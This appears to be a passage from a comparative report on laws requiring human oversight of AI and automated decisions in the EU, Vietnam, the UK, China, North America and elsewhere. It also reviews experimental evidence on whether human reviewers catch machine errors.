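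The principle in Article 4 calls for "the capacity of human intervention over all decisions and actions" of AI systems. It applies to all systems, from medical software to spam filters, except those used solely for defence, security or cryptography. Taken literally, it goes further than anything in the EU's Article 14, but it does not make anyone responsible for intervening. Article 15, which sets specific rules for medium- and low-risk systems, contains no oversight duty. The principle will therefore probably matter most as a guide for officials who write or interpret more detailed rules.

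Article 7 prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying human oversight, intervention, and control mechanisms" that the law provides for. The EU's list of banned practices contains nothing similar. A hospital that switched off the override in a diagnostic system would clearly violate Article 7. "Falsifying" could also cover a manager who records human checks that never took place, which is useful because a false record can make an unsupervised system look compliant.

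The duties apply to high-risk systems, which Article 9 defines as those capable of causing significant harm to life, health, legitimate rights and interests, the public interest or national security. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the science ministry of those with medium or high risk. The prime minister issues a list of high-risk systems and decides which need outside certification before use. For the others, the provider can assess its own compliance.

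Article 14 requires a provider to "design the system to ensure human oversight and human intervention capabilities" and a deployer to ensure "human intervention capabilities during use". These duties are much less specific than the EU's. The article doesn't expressly require a stop button, training for supervisors or any precaution against automation bias. It also doesn't require the deployer to appoint anyone to oversee the system. A company could therefore argue that it had met its duty by keeping a working override, even if no employee had the job of using it. The best counterargument would be the general principle in Article 4.

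Public bodies face stricter rules. Under Article 27, AI "shall not replace the authority and decision-making responsibility of decision-makers", who are responsible for reviewing the results it provides. An agency that runs an AI system that is high-risk or significantly affects human rights, equality or the public interest must write an impact assessment that covers the capacity for human oversight. It must publish the assessment, except for state secrets, business secrets and personal data.

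This fits Science and Technology Minister Nguyen Manh Hung's account of the law. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* reports his view that humans must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters, and describes the approach as "human-in-command". But Article 27 could mainly determine whom to blame unless the government's detailed rules give officials the time and information to find errors.

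Older systems have more time to comply. Those already operating before 1 March 2026 have twelve months, or eighteen if they are in health care, education or finance. A bank's existing credit system, for example, has until around the start of September 2027. The authorities can suspend a system before its deadline if they find that it risks serious harm. The EU's transitional rule is looser, since it sets no final deadline for many older systems.

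### Kazakhstan and Brazil

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law treats human control mainly as a principle. It classifies systems by risk and by how autonomously they make decisions, and makes their owners or operators responsible for managing the risks. Classifying by autonomy is promising for oversight because a system that acts alone needs different supervision from one that offers advice, but it will help only if the more autonomous classes come with specific duties to supervise and intervene.

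Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023 would require organisations that develop or use high-risk AI systems to ensure human oversight of them. The version introduced in May 2023 closely followed Article 14 of the EU's draft AI Act, including its list of what supervisors must be able to do. The Senate passed an amended text on 10 December 2024, which also included a right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems. The bill then needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

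### Japan, India and the United Kingdom

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act directs the government to support AI research and use, and calls on businesses to cooperate with public policy. It does not define a class of high-risk AI and imposes no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can issue guidance. Japanese officials worried that the country was falling behind in AI investment and adoption, and they thought existing laws could deal with many harms.

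Companies can also follow voluntary guidelines from two ministries, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2025). These contain common guidance for all AI businesses and a further part for those involved with advanced systems. The weakness of this approach is that an investigation after a harmful decision can lead to better practice, but comes too late to build an override into the system that made it.

India's electronics and IT ministry endorsed human oversight in governance guidelines published in November 2025, as part of a principle of putting people first, but did not make it legally binding. The ministry concluded that India did not need a separate AI statute at that stage, because existing laws covered many of the risks and early regulation could hold back innovation. That argument is fair for fraud or defamation, which are illegal with or without AI, but less convincing for oversight. India's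 2023 data protection statute has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, so a person refused a loan by software cannot rely on it to demand a human decision.

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. Human oversight was not one of the five. The government argued that regulators knew their sectors better than a new AI authority would, and that a statute could soon be out of date. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

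The British argument works best where a strong regulator already exists. Before a diagnostic device goes on sale, the medicines regulator can examine how a doctor would override it. No comparable regulator approves recruitment software in advance. British data protection law gives people some safeguards against automated decisions, but it does not require every supplier of such software to build in the means to supervise and stop it.

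South Korea's experience gives the three governments some support, since companies there were still asking whether the Act covered them eight months after it took effect. But most of that uncertainty is about which systems the law covers, so it gives no reason to think that building an override or appointing a supervisor is too difficult.

### What lawmakers took from the EU and what they dropped

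The EU's influence is clearest in Vietnam. In *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia considers much of the Vietnamese law's conceptual content to be taken from the EU's AI Act. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the law's high-risk safeguards drew on both the EU and South Korea, while its measures to promote AI resembled Japan's.

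South Korea and Vietnam both kept the idea that stricter duties should depend on risk. They also kept the division between those who build a system and those who put it to use, and the requirement to build in human control from the start. They differ from the EU, and from each other, in the details that determine what a supervisor can do:

| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Several | None in the Act | Several, plus a ban on disabling oversight |
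| What supervisors must be able to do | Five abilities in the statute | Detail in non-binding guidelines | Intervene, with no further detail in the statute |
| Who supervises | Competent, trained people with authority | Independent staff with relevant expertise, under the guidelines | No qualifications in the statute |
| Effect of human review on risk class | No exemption if the system profiles people | Often takes the system out of the class | Not among the listed criteria |
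| Impact assessment | Compulsory for public bodies and some companies | Encouraged, with preference in public procurement | Compulsory for some state agencies |

Neither country's statute includes the EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. South Korea lists biometric analysis for criminal investigations as a high-impact area, but Article 34 applies the same general supervision duty to it as to other high-impact areas. A police force there could comply with the wording of the Act by assigning one person to check a match.

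## When does a person have a right to a human decision?

EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to leave an important decision about a person to software alone. The ban has exceptions, but even when one applies, the person can ask for a human to look at the case. Britain had the same rule until February 2026 and now allows most automated decisions, provided people can challenge them. China, Canada and the United States have their own versions, several of which cover only government agencies. Article 14 of the AI Act sets design requirements for companies, whereas the European rules on automated decisions also give rights to the people affected, such as someone refused a loan or a job.

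### What Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The CJEU is the EU's Court of Justice. It held that the article applies when three conditions are all met:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
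3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's recitals cite as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A film recommendation would normally fail the third condition.

Article 22 describes a "right", and lawyers used to disagree about whether it banned these decisions or merely let people object to them. The Court treated it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody invokes the right. This matters because rejected applicants often don't know that software made the decision.

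Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the article requires only "suitable measures", but the Court read this as including the same three rights. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

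The right to human intervention usually arises after an automated decision. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and the employee who reviews the case may reach the same result. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", without which they could do little more than say they disagree.

### How a credit score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

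SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. That would have meant only the lender had to explain it, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU thought this would encourage companies to circumvent Article 22. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low, so the score already affected the loan applicant significantly.

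As a result, a credit agency in this position needs its own exception. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

The Court held that the decision was made when SCHUFA calculated the score, before any bank employee had opened the file. A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by showing that a bank employee was involved, if that employee nearly always follows the score.

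The ruling's reach is less certain. According to a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), it was far from obvious that a score counted as a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". A bank that often lends to people with low scores, because it also looks at their income and savings, could probably argue that the score did not determine the result. The circumvention argument is also weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank has the information needed to explain them. A case against that bank would depend mainly on whether its staff were really involved in the decision.

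In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

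### Have the EU's reforms changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, but the article had not changed by early December 2026. The proposal is part of a package on data, privacy and cybersecurity reporting. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The Commission wanted Article 22 to list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from the general ban. That may exaggerate the effect, since a rule that permits automated decisions only in three cases still prohibits them in all others.

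A smaller change the Commission proposed, to the contract exception, would probably have mattered more. A bank that employs loan officers will now struggle to show that a fully automated refusal is "necessary" for a contract. The Commission's text would have let the bank rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision.

Member states resisted the change to Article 22, and an early compromise draft in the Council left it out, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the next step was negotiation with the European Parliament and the Commission. The existing article applies until they adopt a change.

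### Britain now allows what it used to prohibit

Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, and restrictions remain for sensitive data. In return, the new text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, requires the organisation to inform people about significant automated decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

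This is a loss for people who object to automation itself. A British loan applicant can ask for a human after being refused, but usually can't insist that the lender use one from the start. But a company that openly automates its decisions and handles challenges well may treat people better than one that hires a clerk to confirm them without review so that it can avoid the rules.

The British text is clearer than the EU's about such clerks. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful, so a future government could approve a fairly weak form of review.

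### When is human involvement real?

Under the 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a decision is still solely automated if human involvement is only token, for example if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result. For the involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

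In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, finding that human involvement in some of the company's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. A regulator later fined Uber €825 million, also under Article 22, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) concludes from the Uber case that whoever makes the decision has to ensure that the human involvement is real. Article 22 therefore does not follow the AI Act's division between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it.

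The most detailed test comes from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
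- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

They should do this for every decision, not just a sample, because the decisions nobody checks are still solely automated. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and the decision is solely automated because staff look at the case only if the customer challenges the result. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, since the designers haven't considered any particular customer.

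The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how these criteria apply in recruitment. Most employers the ICO dealt with believed that their software only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate but concentrated on those the tool had marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the red candidates had received solely automated decisions, even though a manager had clicked to reject each of them.

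In a single recruitment round, the successful candidate can therefore get a human decision while rejected candidates, who are the most likely to complain, do not. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Employers can either have a person properly review every candidate or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

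The ICO's criteria are not final. Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November 2026. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In a passage quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee concluded that having a person in the loop does not by itself make that person's involvement meaningful. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in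 the time available.

The committee's independence requirement is harder to satisfy than most of the ICO's criteria. An employer can give a manager training and authority, but it can't easily stop a red label from influencing what the manager thinks of a CV. Hiding the label at first might help, but it would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save. The committee's finding has no legal force. The committee also recommended a new AI law with a duty to tell people when AI is in use. The government had not introduced this law when *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the committee's proposals.

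All these tests examine the conditions under which someone reviews a decision, and none requires evidence that the reviewer catches errors. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* criticises both EU laws on similar grounds and calls for continuous assessment of how effective human control is. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, warns that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic (EDPS, 2025). Experiments on human reviewers support that warning. Still, testing conditions has a practical advantage, because a regulator can check a reviewer's workload and powers without knowing the correct answer in every case.

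### China: a right to refuse

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a person ask an organisation to explain an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and refuse to accept the decision if it was made solely by automated means. The article also requires transparent decisions and fair results, and it prohibits unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade.

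Article 24 is stronger than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it has no exception for contracts or consent. If an applicant refused an automated decision, a Chinese lender could not rely on the applicant's earlier consent to override the refusal. But the person has to object, whereas the EU's prohibition applies automatically. Article 24 also gives no express right to present one's case to a human reviewer after objecting, and it doesn't define how much human involvement prevents a decision from being "solely" automated. A lender that has a clerk confirm every score could claim that the right to refuse does not apply.

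### Canada and the US government: rules for public agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments, so it would apply to a decision about a public benefit but not a bank loan. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The levels reflect how seriously the decisions could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, how long the effects would last and whether they could be reversed.

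At levels I and II, where effects are usually brief and reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision.

This seems a sensible way to use scarce staff, because a clerk who doesn't have to approve thousands of trivial decisions has more time for the serious ones. At the upper levels, the person also gets a human decision without having to ask for it. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own system, and a hurried official could still sign whatever the system recommends.

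In the United States, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. This definition depends on the role of the output, so a system can still be covered when an official signs the decision. Agencies must test such systems, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

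The phrase "where appropriate" leaves agencies a lot of discretion, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements in particular cases. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a person who doesn't get a review can't simply sue for breach of it.

### California and Colorado

American lawmakers have not agreed on what human review should involve. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found that some bills prohibit businesses from relying solely on AI, some require a human to make the final decision, and others call for "oversight", "meaningful review" or "intervention". California and Colorado show how much the choice among these requirements matters.

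California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people, explain on request how the technology works and let them opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

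These rules don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This resembles the ICO's test, and a clerk who only reads a score would fail it. However, California's privacy statute excludes personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so these rules won't help many people who are refused a bank loan, even though lending is on the list.

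Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care among the areas covered.

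After an unfavourable decision, the person can ask how to correct inaccurate data and request meaningful human review. The business has to provide the review only if this is "commercially reasonable", according to *Colorado's AI Landscape* by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries most likely to use such technology are exempt.

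Colorado still has the better starting point. A rule limited to "solely" automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a token human and then argue about whether that person was really involved. Under Colorado's test, adding a human makes no difference if the software had a material influence on the decision. SCHUFA moves EU law partly in the same direction, at least for scores that one company sells to another.

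### A loan refused in seconds

Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a score just below the cut-off. The score is wrong because the bank's records include a debt owed by somebody else with the same name. A clerk with the formal power to approve the loan sees the score, spends five seconds on the file and confirms the refusal without opening the applicant's documents.

None of the laws sets a minimum review time, and five seconds might be enough to see that an application was unsigned. It isn't enough to consider the applicant's finances, so under the EU guidelines and the ICO's draft criteria the bank has made a solely automated decision. The applicant's position would then be as follows, assuming that the Colorado law has taken effect and the lender is not exempt:

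| | EU | UK | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clerk's approval take the case outside the rules? | No, because it is a formality | No, for the same reason | No, because the score materially influenced the refusal |
| Could the bank lawfully automate the refusal? | Only under one of the three exceptions | Generally yes, with safeguards | Yes, with disclosure |
| What can the applicant demand? | An explanation, human intervention, a chance to give her side and to contest the result | Information about the decision, human intervention, a chance to give her side and to contest the result | A way to correct the data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
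| Can she go to court over a breach? | Yes | Yes | No, only the attorney general can act |

The EU applicant has the strongest claim because she can challenge the automation as well as the result. If the bank can't show that an exception applies, the refusal was unlawful even if the score was correct. She can complain to the data protection authority and claim compensation for any damage. If a credit agency calculated the score and the bank nearly always follows it, she can demand an explanation from the agency too.

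In Britain, her main argument would be that the debt is not hers, and she could ask for someone with the authority to reconsider the application. A second clerk who looked only at the same score would not be meaningfully reconsidering it. In Colorado, correcting the record may be more useful than the human review, since the bank could argue that reviewing every small loan would cost too much. US federal credit law separately entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal, which may reveal the mistaken debt.

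None of these regimes gives her a right to the loan. A careful reviewer could remove the debt from her file and still decide that her income is too low.

Her main difficulty in Europe would be proving how little the clerk did, since the bank may write in its refusal letter only that it "reviewed" her application. The GDPR helps by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the ICO expects them to record how a human was involved in each decision. A log showing that the clerk closed hundreds of files, each within seconds of opening it, would be strong evidence for her, but she may need a regulator or a court to obtain it.

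## Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers miss many of a machine's mistakes and overturn some outputs that were right. When the machine is usually right, review can therefore add more errors than it removes. Reviewers do better with feedback and rewards for accuracy. AI support has clearly improved some kinds of medical screening. The laws covered so far rarely require proof that review helps.

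### Recent experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how readily people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. In three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. They could usually consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give that wrong answer on about half the puzzles.

In the first experiment, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and only 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Access also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points. The exact rates may not carry over to real decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, because the puzzles had no such consequences and the chatbot was wrong half the time, more often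 than a bank would accept.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied a task closer to the work that the law regulates. They gave 528 people in the United States four minutes per job to pick three of five applicants for interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without recommendations, or with even-handed ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When simulated software recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Some participants shifted their choices towards the recommendations despite thinking they were poor.

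The four serious applicants were equally good, so no single shortlist looked like a mistake. The bias was visible only across many shortlists, which a recruiter filling one vacancy would never see. The experiment is therefore better evidence that individual reviewers can't filter out a system's bias than that they overlook obvious errors. The participants were also members of an online panel, and most had little or no hiring experience.

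For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues worked with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to recruit 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

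One group of professionals decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. Although the researchers told participants which kind of system they had, the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither gender, and those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove the professionals' bias about nationality.

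Yet the professionals ignored much of the advice. Even when the software rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and report that they did not observe automation bias. The result is a problem for any employer or regulator that treats frequent disagreement with the software as a sign of healthy oversight, because the professionals disagreed often and the discrimination still affected their choices.

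The gap between 90% and 55% probably arose because Wilson and Sim's participants had almost nothing to distinguish the applicants except the recommendation, while the professionals could compare age, education, income and interview scores, and had just written down what they cared about.

### Where AI support has worked

The best evidence of benefit comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings did not rise. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients with AI support, compared with 40.4% without it.

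Both trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't, and neither included a group in which the AI decided alone. They show that AI helps doctors find disease, but not that doctors catch the AI's errors. Smaller studies that planted errors had less encouraging results. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

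Language models pose the same problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the first group would have done better alone.

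Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In another trial that Sánchez covers, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), an earlier meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern more widely: people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. This is a demanding comparison, since a team can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the AI.

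Most of this research relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. Participants may check a loan application less carefully than a loan officer would, because they will never meet the applicant. But they may also check more carefully than a loan officer who has already reviewed hundreds of files that week.

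### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong. That gives 500 wrong outputs and 9,500 right ones. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The number of errors left after review is:

500 × (1 − *c*) + 9,500 × *f*

Review reduces errors only if 500 × *c* is larger than 9,500 × *f*, or equivalently, if *f* is less than *c* divided by 19. The table gives the number of errors left after review, compared with 500 without it.

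| Wrong outputs corrected | Errors left if 1% of right outputs overturned | If 3% overturned | If 5% overturned | Break-even share of right outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 495 | 685 | 875 | 1.05% |
| 50% | 345 | 535 | 725 | 2.63% |
| 80% | 195 | 385 | 575 | 4.21% |

Even a reviewer who corrected every wrong output would do more harm than good by overturning more than about 5.3% of the right ones.

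In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the machine's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. At those rates, a reviewer checking 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, would correct 101 errors and introduce about 694, raising the total to about 1,093. This generously assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. Reviewers with these rates would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong more than about 27% of the time. People who knew that a machine was usually right would presumably overturn it less often, so the calculation illustrates a risk rather than forecasting a result. It helps explain Vaccaro's result, because a more accurate machine leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to overturn.

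A simple count of errors also treats them all as equally bad. If wrongly cutting off someone's benefits does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing them, a reviewer who prevents a few wrongful cut-offs can wrongly continue benefits in several other cases and still reduce the total harm. An organisation therefore has to decide which errors matter most before it can say whether review is worthwhile.

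### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is partly reasonable, because most checks on a machine that is nearly always right find nothing. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when failures are rare. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. It cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below the level without AI.

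Reviewers may also accept advice selectively, when it fits their prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier studies in which officials trusted software more if it confirmed their own judgement, and they report that the professionals in their own study followed the discriminatory system more often when it shared their preferences. However, the professionals' preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices about as strongly without AI as with it. Their prejudices therefore still affected the decisions they made with AI, though the software did not amplify them.

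Long use of a system can also erode the skill a reviewer needs. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Something other than AI use may have changed between the two periods, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which had 485 participants, people accepted about three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers whether or not they had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. But the limit cut the share of puzzles they could solve unaided from 46.9% to 32.6%. A hurried reviewer who rejects a bad output is therefore less likely to replace it with a good one.

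Some reviewers see the error but lack the power to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare debts, staff had targets that rewarded them for sending more notices.

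The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in her analogy the human operator absorbs the blame to protect the technological system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The car alerted her 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She was not blameless, but accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. The Polish advisers fit Elish's idea better, since they were responsible for decisions they could not freely change.

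### What improves review

Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback have some of the clearest effects on how many mistakes they catch. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and rejected fewer of its right answers than the control group did. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers. At these rates, about 1,030 errors would remain in the example of 10,000 decisions. Immediate feedback is also hard to arrange in lending or recruitment, where nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

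General training seems less effective. Twenty hours of AI literacy training did not protect the 44 physicians from planted errors. The EDPS recommends showing trainees cases in which the system failed, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an unconscious bias test before seeing the CVs. These participants selected applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

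Interface design can help, but explanations do not reliably help, because a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations led to significantly less accurate choices.

Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six fictional patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Three other language models produced the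 ratings, so part of the checking moved from physicians to machines. This may be a good idea, but it would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

The evidence on reviewers' authority and workload comes mostly from failures like those in Poland and Australia rather than from trials. The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time and ensure they do not fear punishment for overruling the system. It also suggests having them record their own judgement before they see the system's output. For critical decisions, it describes review by two people, who can work in sequence, or in parallel without knowing each other's answers. It would be sensible to read the AI Act's rule on separate checks of biometric matches as meaning parallel review.

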